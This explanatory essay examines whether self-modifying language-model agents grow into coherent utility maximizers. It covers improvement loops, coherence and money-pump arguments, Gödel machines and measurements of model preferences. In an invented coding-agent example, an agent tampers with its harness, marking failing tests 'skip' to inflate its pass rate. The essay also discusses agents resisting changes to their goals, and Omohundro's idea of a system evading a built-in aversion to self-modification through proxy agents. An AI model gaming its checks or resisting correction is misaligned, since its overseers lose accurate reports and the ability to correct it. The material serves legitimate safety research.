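# Do self-modifying language-model agents become more coherent optimizers over iterations?

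## What self-modifying agents are and what coherence means

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that changes its own instructions, memory, code or underlying model and then runs with those changes. Almost all current examples are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Research on them has grown quickly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) searched for papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement and found fewer than ten per quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

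According to an old argument in AI safety, an agent that keeps rewriting itself will come to behave like a consistent maximizer of one fixed goal. Experimenters can now test this, at least on a small scale. But "rewriting itself" can refer to very different operations, and an agent can become more consistent in one sense but not in others.

### The model and its harness

A language model by itself reads a text, produces a continuation and stops. It cannot open a file or recall yesterday's conversation. To make an agent, engineers put the model in a loop with tools, so that it can act, look at the result and act again. The code and text around the model that turn its outputs into actions are the harness, sometimes called the scaffold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as the model plus the harness.

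Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a bug. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request, a list of tools and any stored notes that look relevant. The model outputs a line of text requesting a particular file. The harness opens the file, appends its contents to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

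Everything in that description except the model is ordinary text and code. People can inspect and edit it, and Chen, Wang and Qu point out that the agent can too. Such editing is the most literal way an AI agent now rewrites itself.

### The improvement loop

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, divide each round of self-modification into three steps. In the first, P, the current agent constructs a candidate, usually a copy of itself with something changed. In the second, F, a judge examines or runs the candidate and returns it with feedback. In the third, R, a rule uses the feedback to settle which version goes forward. If Aₜ stands for the whole agent, model and harness together, after t rounds, then

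Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

An iteration is one pass through this loop, and a lineage is the chain of accepted versions from the first agent to a later one. Because Aₜ is part of P, the agent that writes the next change is a product of earlier changes. Rereading and correcting a draft does not count as an iteration, because nothing carries over to the next task. Some systems replace the current version at each iteration, which leaves a single chain. Others keep an archive and branch from older versions, and a few combine pieces from several branches.

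Where a lineage goes depends on the rule in the third step as well as on the agent. Zhou and colleagues describe an invented agent that keeps getting errors from its search tool when it requests papers from a given date range. The agent reads its own logs, finds that they omit the details of its requests, and edits the logging code. The search still fails, but in the next round the agent sees from the fuller logs that the tool rejects the date format, and fixes it. A rule that keeps a change only when the score rises would have discarded the first edit, which the second depended on. At least one published system, Ecdysis, uses such a rule.

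### What changes and what stays fixed

A self-modifying agent can change its prompt, memory, harness code or weights. The prompt is the simplest of these. A system called GEPA changes it by reading records of past runs, proposing new instructions and testing them before adopting them. ReasoningBank changes memory by drawing short strategies from past successes and failures, which it retrieves for later tasks. Harness code includes the agent's tools and the logic that decides when to call the model. Weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. In SEAL, the model writes its own training material and is trained on it, and the updated model's performance serves as the reward for writing better material.

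*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups the first three as changes to the harness and contrasts them with the fourth, changes to the weights. Harness changes are typically faster, easier to undo and more tied to a particular context. Weight changes take longer, use more computing and alter behaviour across contexts. A person can also read an edited prompt line by line, but nobody can read a weight update that way, which matters to anyone concerned with an agent's goals.

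In most experiments with self-rewriting agents, the model's weights stay fixed. The model has the same trained dispositions at the fiftieth iteration as at the first, so any gain or loss in coherence has to come from changes in text and code.

Often the rule that selects changes stays fixed too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes several well-known systems that pass modified programs from version to version while the outer search and acceptance rules stay the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise describes many current systems as adapting persistently without necessarily modifying their update procedures. Even Hyperagents, which allows edits to both the program that solves tasks and the program that proposes edits, does not put every evaluation and acceptance rule within the agent's reach. This limits what the experiments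 can show about the old argument, which concerns agents that choose changes in light of their own goals, because in much of the evidence the changes are selected by a rule that humans wrote.

### Two kinds of judge

The rule needs a verdict to act on. One source is an outside score: the experimenters run the candidate on tasks with known answers, or on software tests that either pass or fail. The other is the model itself, which reads the candidate or its results and gives an opinion. (A separate model acting as judge falls somewhere between the two.)

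Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for loops whose products help make the next improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) coded 90 studies that use this term for their own systems. In 20 of them, the agent's own judgement was part of the signal that steered development, and the count rises to 34 if other learned judges are included. In 14, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and eight of these reported no fixed outside reference for doing so. The counts are approximate because an AI assistant did the first pass of the coding and made many more errors than the human coder who checked a sample.

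An outside score is generally safer than a model's own judgment. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the available signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals. But a test score is still a proxy score, a measurable quantity that the loop optimizes in place of what its designers want, and an agent may find ways to raise it without achieving what they want. A model that judges itself may well approve the mistakes it was inclined to make. The usual check on both problems is a held-out test, one not used to choose which changes to keep.

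### From proof to testing

In 1965, long before language models, the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technology that AI systems, human researchers and their equipment could carry on together, which is broader than the common picture of one program editing its own source code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a more specific notion to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on "seed AI" in the 2000s, where self-improvement means that a system gets better at improving itself, not just at some task.

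Programs that edited their own methods existed by the 1980s. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code and rewrote them, although Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987 that a human user had to keep pruning the bad ones. Schmidhuber's own "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s undid self-modifications that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. In 2003 he described the Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of its own code once it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial.

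Recent systems have returned to trial and error, making a change, running the result and checking the score. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine validates its modifications this way while keeping an archive of varied agents. Trials work even on systems about which nobody has a useful proof, but they establish only that one version scored higher than another on certain tasks, which is much less than a proof would establish.

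### How far the loops have come

The 2026 surveys largely agree on the state of the field. Agents can make useful changes to themselves and keep them. A second survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), adds that some systems have improved how they produce later changes in limited settings, but concludes that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". *AI4AI Survey* (2026) finds limited evidence for persistent or compounding gains, and that humans still largely set the goals and the criteria for success. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen, Wang and Qu collected study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard.

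A better agent is not necessarily a better improver. Scores may rise along a lineage because later versions are better at making changes, or because the same procedure has run more times. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to give an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare what they produce. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's sample of 90 studies, 26 claim a better improver, and four of those made this comparison. Only 20 of the 90 ran the whole loop two or more times and audited the outcomes.

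Liu and colleagues report two of the more direct comparisons between updated and original improvers. In MetaRSI-v1, the updated improver raised the score of a common starting system by 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. Over five terms, the gains totaled 26.2 and 20.7 points, and the gain per term shrank for both. In AIDE², a system that evolves research agents, an agent produced by the loop finished at about 0.780 and the original improver at about 0.782 after three runs each, a result its developers call inconclusive.

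This evidence is incomplete because, as Chen, Wang and Qu warn, practice inside the leading AI companies is visible only through what the companies publish. But researchers don't have to wait for acceleration to study coherence. A lineage with ten accepted changes is already long enough to measure whether its preferences have become more orderly or its goal has changed.

### Three meanings of coherence

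Preference consistency is how well an agent's choices fit a single utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A fits no utility function, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. Experimenters can offer options in pairs and count cycles like this one.

Error consistency is how far an agent's failures repeat in the same direction from run to run instead of scattering. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) makes this precise with a standard piece of statistics:

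error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between runs. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. If bias² contributes 9 units of error and variance contributes 1, error-incoherence is 0.1, and most of the error repeats from run to run. An agent with low error-incoherence can therefore still perform badly. The paper associates failures dominated by bias with the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, and failures dominated by variance with something closer to industrial accidents.

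Goal stability is the degree to which an agent or its successors keep pursuing the goal they started with, and goal drift is movement away from that goal. An agent's preferences could be perfectly orderly on Monday and different but equally orderly on Friday.

None of these is ability, which is simply how much the agent gets right. An invented coding agent shows how far the four can come apart. Its owner wants the faults in some accounting software truly repaired. The loop keeps any change that does not lower the share of automated tests that pass. After each iteration an outsider takes four measurements:

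- ten unseen bugs with ten attempts at each, where a person checks whether the repair is correct;
- the share of failed attempts that repeat the commonest wrong repair for that bug;
- twenty sets of three possible patches, offered in pairs, with a count of the sets that produce a cycle;
- twenty tasks in which the quickest route to a passing test is to weaken the test, with a count of how often the agent repairs the fault instead.

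| Version | Correct repairs (of 100) | Failures repeating the commonest mistake | Preference cycles (of 20) | Owner's goal kept (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 60% | 6 | 14 |
| After iteration 1 (prompt) | 50 | 30% | 1 | 14 |
| After iteration 2 (memory) | 60 | 80% | 5 | 19 |
| After iteration 3 (harness code) | 55 | 80% | 0 | 4 |

In the first iteration, the agent adds to its prompt an instruction to prefer readable patches to fast ones, and fast ones to short ones. Its choices almost immediately start to follow this ranking, so its preference consistency rises. But readable rewrites touch more of the program, so its failures are more scattered and its error consistency falls. It fails as often as before, so its ability hasn't changed.

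In the second case, the agent saves notes to memory. One records the owner's remark that nobody should weaken a test, and goal stability improves. Another says that the program stores amounts in whole euros. This is true of most files, so the agent makes a correct repair in ten more of the hundred attempts, but it keeps making the same wrong repair in the remaining files. The other notes praise different styles of patch. The harness retrieves different ones depending on which pair of patches the agent is comparing, so the cycles in its preferences return.

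In the third iteration, the agent edits its harness to label any test still failing after three attempts "skip". The new code also always chooses whichever of two patches clears the tests sooner. The pass rate jumps, so the loop keeps the change. The change is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score without achieving what it was meant to measure. It is also harness tampering, a change to the harness that makes results look better, or breaks the rules for producing them, without improving ability. The note about tests is still in memory, but it has no effect because the new code runs without calling the model. The agent's preferences no longer contain any cycles, but correct repairs drop to 55 and the agent keeps to the owner's goal in four tasks out of twenty.

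## Theory: why self-modification might or might not produce coherence

The invented coding agent ended up with perfectly orderly preferences by accident, because one of its edits happened to impose an order. According to the old argument, order should arrive for a reason. Inconsistent preferences cost an agent something, and an agent that can edit itself will sooner or later stop paying. The argument has four premises:

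1. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses by its own lights: it ends up with less of what it wants than it could have had.
2. An agent able to modify itself notices these losses and repairs the preferences behind them.
3. After enough repairs, the agent approximates a maximizer of one utility function.
4. The goal in that utility function is probably not ours, and the agent will protect it.

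In the best-known version, *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, and that this will lead them to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act as an economist's rational agent would. By "drives" he means tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he doubts they are easy to counteract. In a talk on the paper, *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he imagines designers who give a system a revulsion to changing its own code. The system would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve. It might build a proxy agent to run the modified computation, or add an interpreted layer that it can edit without changing its source code.

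The first three premises concern preference consistency and the fourth concerns goal stability, but none concerns error consistency. The first three also don't imply that the agent's goal is bad, since a consistent agent can have any goal. The claim that its goal probably differs from ours needs separate support, from the difficulty of specifying or training the goal people intend. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains why a mismatch would matter. More resources help with most goals, so a rational system will seek them almost regardless of its goal. He also describes a chess robot that would resist a change to its utility function, though he allows for rare exceptions.

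### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays 1 unit each time. It preferred every swap, but it ends up with A and 7 units, when it could have kept A and all 10 units by refusing every offer.

This is a money pump. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a person with circular preferences among pizza toppings pays to swap toppings and ends up with the one they started with, minus a penny. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another available strategy does strictly better. The person is worse off by their own standards, so no outsider has to decide which topping is best. The penny can stand for time, energy or any other resource the person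 could have used.

Cycles are only part of the matter, because maximizing expected utility also requires consistency about risk. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on human choice. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. The first preference then requires

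u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)

and the second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which doubles to

0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m).

No utility function satisfies both preferences. Yudkowsky shows how this inconsistency can lose the player money by adding a switch, initially set to the $1 million option, and a coin toss that decides whether the game happens at all. Before the toss, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to $5 million. If the game goes ahead, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back.

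Yudkowsky concludes from cases like these that if an agent never visibly defeats itself, people can view it as maximizing expected utility. He concedes in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a machine much more capable than people would still look coherent to them, because they could not see where it might be going in circles. This claim is weaker than premise 3, and it is as much about observers as about the agent.

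### Preferences with gaps

The mathematical result closest to premise 3 is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- completeness: for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent;
- transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z;
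- independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not reverse the preference between them;
- continuity: if X beats Y and Y beats Z, some gamble between X and Z beats Y, and Y beats some other such gamble.

The theorem does not show that an agent that violates its conditions will lose anything or be exploited. That requires a separate argument, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks fails for the first condition, completeness. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent might prefer neither. If it were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the dollar added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

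A trader can try to pump this agent too. Call the egg with a dollar A, the album B, and the egg alone A−. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between each of them and B. It starts with A. The trader offers B, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A. The trader then offers A−, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

But the agent's preferences never required it to make both trades. Under a rule Thornley gives, an agent that has turned down an option X will not later choose anything it likes less than X. So after trading A for B, it refuses to trade B for A− and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A− to B.

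Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, which pushes the agent toward C, even though it prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so both remaining options are worse than the one it turned down. An agent that looked ahead would have chosen A and avoided this situation.

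Premise 2 may therefore not apply to a self-modifying agent that follows the rule, because the agent suffers no loss from its gaps and so has no reason of this kind to close them. It could modify itself many times and never become representable by a single utility function. However, the rule requires memory. If a harness discards the agent's records between tasks, an agent that turned down A yesterday could accept A− today. A change to an agent's memory could therefore expose it to losses even if its preferences stay the same.

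More broadly, Thornley complains that writers on AI safety keep citing coherence theorems that do not exist. He defines a coherence theorem as a proof that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with badly formed probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022, but he assumes completeness when arguing for the other three.

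One commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a small theorem. Let P(X, Y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from X to Y, and suppose no round trip costs it money overall. Then if P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z) are both positive, P(Z, X) must be negative, since otherwise the agent would lose money going from X through Y and Z back to X. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, because it gives P a value for every pair. The commenter thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, but agreed that completeness is open to doubt and that such theorems cannot establish a risk from AI by themselves.

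So premise 1 is well supported for cycles, at least where an agent faces a series of trades and cares about what it pays. It is much less well supported for gaps, which must be closed for premise 3 to hold.

### Does maximizing utility mean anything?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes the inference from coherence to danger. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, reconstructs his reasoning from two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing a utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes after each possible history of the world and 0 to everything else, yet nobody has reason to fear it. By the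 same reasoning, the agent that paid 3 to get A back may not have made a mistake, since it may simply have wanted that sequence of trades.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that an observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behavior, but thinks this leaves out the agent's actual internal preferences, which may conflict. She describes a bot that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. The bot may just like agreeing to things. But if it wants both a better membership and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, and changing will alter its behavior.

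Grace also thinks such reforms typically make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring one exact sequence of purchases. It will then want roughly what it wanted before but waste less effort. Training pushes in the same direction, because a process that rewards results will penalize an agent that spends its time going in circles, even if that behavior maximizes some exotic utility function.

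Grace distinguishes three ways this pressure could act on a real system. The agent may reform itself, its designers or a selection procedure may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete others. Premise 2 covers only the first. Most current self-modification loops use the second, because an outside rule decides which changes survive. Evidence from these loops can support Grace's general claim without showing that any agent noticed and repaired an inconsistency.

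Grace does not claim that this pressure will make agents coherent. She notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Nobody knows how strong the pressure would be in an AI system, and it may not apply at all. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the arguments cover only creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Experimenters have to find out whether a language model with a prompt and some tools has such preferences or only habits that resemble them from outside.

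### Rewriting only on proof

The Gödel machine is often the model people have in mind when they imagine ideal self-improvement. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The starting code also contains axioms describing the hardware, the code itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. A typical one is expected future reward:

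u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and attempted proofs. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that doing so now yields higher utility than leaving the code unchanged.

The comparison takes later rewrites into account, because a machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching, and the value of waiting includes any better rewrite it might find. Schmidhuber proves that each accepted rewrite is therefore globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine may even replace its proof searcher. But it must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because it lacks time or suitable axioms, or because of the limits that Kurt Gödel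 found in formal systems.

For premises 2 and 3, it matters that a human writes the utility function into the axioms before the machine starts running. An agent with circular preferences could not start, because no utility function can represent them. The proof condition may preserve the machine's initial coherence through any number of rewrites. Current language-model agents lack both the proof and the explicit utility function, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either consistency or a stable goal from them.

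### When an agent would change its own goal

Even a perfectly rational agent may or may not protect its goal, depending on how it evaluates the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that at every step chooses an action in the world and its next policy or utility function. They compare three ways of valuing a choice. In the formulas below, uₜ is the agent's current utility function and uₜ₊₁ is the one it will have after the choice. V is the expected value of what follows under a given policy, π is the policy being evaluated, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy the agent will actually follow after the choice. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less.

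| Agent | Value of a choice | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)] | Wants a utility function that is easier to satisfy |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ + γV(π)] | Indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)] | Avoids changes that are bad by its current utility function |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By submitting a certain command, the agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.5 per step. Honest play is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total, and scoring 1 forever is worth 10. The hedonistic agent compares these totals and submits the command. The realistic agent uses its current utility function to estimate how well its altered self would play. That self would score 1 however it played,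 so it might earn only 0.1 per step by the original function, for a total of 1. The realistic agent therefore keeps its utility function. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before either way, so it might or might not submit the command.

Everitt and colleagues prove that when a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. Omohundro's drive to preserve goals therefore requires an agent to foresee how a modification will change its behaviour and to judge the result by its current utility function. A language-model agent that edits its prompt without predicting how the edit will change its choices looks most like the ignorant agent, which lacks this foresight.

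This stability means that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers made a mistake in the original utility function. The proof also leaves open whether the agent would alter the chess program to report false wins. An agent could tamper with the input to its utility function in this way without changing the function itself.

The proof also assumes an agent that always picks the best action, and the result changes sharply without that assumption. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε in discounted value. After t steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss is

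min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.93 at the 44th, and the full 10 at the 67th. The possible loss grows because the agent discounts future rewards. Losing all reward after the next 66 steps lowers its current valuation by less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may hand control to a successor that behaves well for 66 steps and then achieves nothing.

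Mistaken knowledge is much less dangerous in this model. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε = 0.01 at each step, the worst-case loss is 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 here, and it does not grow with time. Such an agent keeps its slightly wrong goal and refuses changes that look worse by that goal. Tětek and colleagues present worst-case bounds and do not predict that every imperfect agent will decline this far. They also assume unlimited power to self-modify and no human correction. But current agents do make imperfect choices, so the model does not guarantee that their goals will survive many rounds of self-modification.

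### When improvement runs out

The old argument also needs time: enough iterations for repairs to accumulate. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when a loop of self-revision must level off. Let V(z₀) be the quality of the first draft on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ηₜ be the guaranteed gain in round t. Since quality cannot exceed 1,

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

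If quality has a fixed ceiling, the gains per round must shrink toward zero as the loop continues. For example, a loop that starts at 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1 can gain at least 0.05 per round for at most 12 rounds. Quality can rise by at least some fixed amount every round indefinitely only if its measure has no maximum, and a benchmark that reports the percentage of tasks solved has a maximum of 100%.

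Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is elementary. Their substantive claim is about what can raise the ceiling on improvement. They assume that rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of changes an agent can reach while its weights stay fixed. For example, an agent might write a script for running tests in isolation, keep it, and then attempt patches it previously couldn't check. They also assume that the weights impose a final limit, so improvement must eventually stop, though it may speed up or slow down before then. The set of reachable changes must keep growing for the agent to keep escaping the ceiling, but the gains may shrink even if it does.

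The data from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are consistent with gains levelling off but cannot show why. An agent running on Claude Sonnet had four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. Its average gain over its best previous score fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029. However, solved tasks counted as zero gain in the later averages, and the remaining tasks were harder. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of changed code also fell from one commit to the next, but 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools show the same pattern. The agent in these loops revised software but did not modify itself. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a test that holds the model fixed and gives the agent progressively more tools, up to the ability to write and keep its own, but they did not run it.

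The ceiling applies to the quality of the agent's work. Its preferences could keep changing after its scores stop rising, or settle long before, depending partly on the acceptance rule. If every edit must raise the score, the loop will accept almost none near the ceiling. A loop that accepts any edit that doesn't lower the score, like the one in the invented example, can keep accepting edits indefinitely, and the score then gives them no direction.

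### Preferences the benchmark never tests

When changes are selected by benchmark score, selection favors or disfavors a preference only through its effect on that score. Suppose a coding agent prefers to ask its owner before deleting files, and no benchmark task involves deletion or permission. If asking has no effect on the score, selection neither strengthens nor weakens the preference. Accepted changes may still shift it as a side effect, in no particular direction, which would be goal drift without optimization. If each change moves the preference's strength one unit up or down at random, its typical distance from the starting point grows as the square root of the number of changes, reaching about 3 units after 10 changes and 10 units after 100.

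Perhaps more often, the untested preference affects the score indirectly. Asking for permission uses steps, so an agent with a step limit will finish fewer tasks if it asks often. The loop then selects against asking, even though nobody designed a test for it. A preference can also spread because the edit that introduces it raises the score in another way. For example, an edit that makes an agent more persistent might raise its score and also make it more reluctant to accept that a task is forbidden.

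Benchmark scores would usually not reveal circular preferences. The agent in the money pump lost money because it faced three linked trades and carried its losses from one to the next. A benchmark of separate tasks has no such sequence across tasks, so an agent can prefer readable patches to fast ones, fast ones to short ones, and short ones to readable ones without losing points. A cycle can affect the score only within a single task, for example if the agent keeps rewriting one patch until it runs out of steps. Selection should therefore make agents more consistent about things that affect their scores, such as time and failed tests, and leave them roughly as inconsistent as before about everything else.

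With fixed weights, a preference that the edited text and code do not influence should not change at all.

### What each premise predicts

If premise 1 holds for language-model agents, those with more cycles in their preferences should lose more in linked trades, measured in something they demonstrably value. Gaps in preferences are also departures from a utility function. To distinguish a gap from indifference, experimenters need to offer a pair of options, then improve one slightly and offer the pair again. Agents with gaps but no cycles should lose little if they remember what they turned down, and more if the harness erases that memory.

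An experiment could test premise 2 by showing an agent a record of its own inconsistent choices and letting it edit itself in response. If the premise holds, cycles in the agent's choices should become rarer over later iterations, including among options it has not seen before, and rarer than in a comparison lineage with the same number of accepted edits but no such record. If cycles became rarer in both lineages, that would suggest selection or a side effect of editing, and would not show whether the agent repairs itself.

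If premise 3 is true, a utility function fitted to an agent's choices in one area should predict its choices in other areas better with each iteration, and the agent's preferential gaps should close. If the agent became more consistent only on tasks resembling the benchmark, that would fit the selection account and count against the premise. Evidence that more capable systems are less coherent would also count against the premise, if it applied to preferences as well as errors.

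If premise 4 is true, an agent with permission to rewrite the statement of its own goal should leave it intact even if a different goal would raise its score, and should resist when its owner tries to change it. Everitt and colleagues' result limits this prediction to agents that can forecast the effects of an edit, so an experimenter should ask for that forecast before offering the edit. If an agent predicts the change correctly and accepts it anyway, that would be strong evidence against the premise. Acceptance by an agent that didn't foresee the change would show only that it lacked the foresight that goal preservation requires.

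## Measurements of coherence in models that do not modify themselves

To find out whether rewriting itself makes an agent more coherent, researchers need to know how coherent it was at the start. Measurements of fixed models provide that baseline. They are also an easy way to test the idea behind premise 3, that coherence comes with capability. If it does, larger models should be more coherent than smaller ones before any of them has modified itself.

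### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence that larger models are more coherent comes from their stated choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers A is recorded as having no preference.

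Repeated questions give a probability of choosing x over y, and the next step is to find a utility function that would produce those probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The predicted chance of choosing x is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and each has variance 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about a selection of them, fitted the means and variances, and checked the fitted utilities against choices they had held back. This last step matters because a utility function invented to fit past choices would have no particular success with new ones.

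Accuracy on the unseen pairs rose steadily with model size. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random triples of outcomes for cyclic preferences. A model choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

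These results support the part of premise 3 that concerns cycles, but provide little evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues take a model's growing decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are becoming complete. However, the prompt accepts only A or B, so even Thornley's agent, which has no preference between the egg and the wedding album, would have to pick one.

One of the study's results is evidence against consistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. Larger models' choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve better and an exponential curve worse. A hyperbolic discounter can reverse its preferences as time passes. For example, if it divides each sum by one plus the number of months it must wait, it values $100 in 12 months at 7.7 and $115 in 13 months at 8.2, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A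 year later, the $100 is available at once and the $115 is worth only 57.5, so it prefers the $100. An exponential discounter never reverses in this way. The reversal assumes that the model would apply the same curve a year later, which nobody checked, but even without that assumption, the curve differs from the one a consistent planner would have.

The study is also relevant to premise 4. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to having their strong preferences reversed. Omohundro's argument predicts this aversion, but the result concerns what models say they would prefer, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that present models actively resist such changes.

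None of these models had modified itself, so whatever coherence they have came from training. The fitted utilities of larger models also resemble one another, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, models could become more consistent with scale without any model detecting a loss and correcting for it.

### Making an option slightly better

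A model may rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently and still lack values that extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by checking whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved A to B. They took statements from the list used in *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They call the resulting series of seven a ladder. A ladder for a statement about a recession might run from a severe slump to a mild one.

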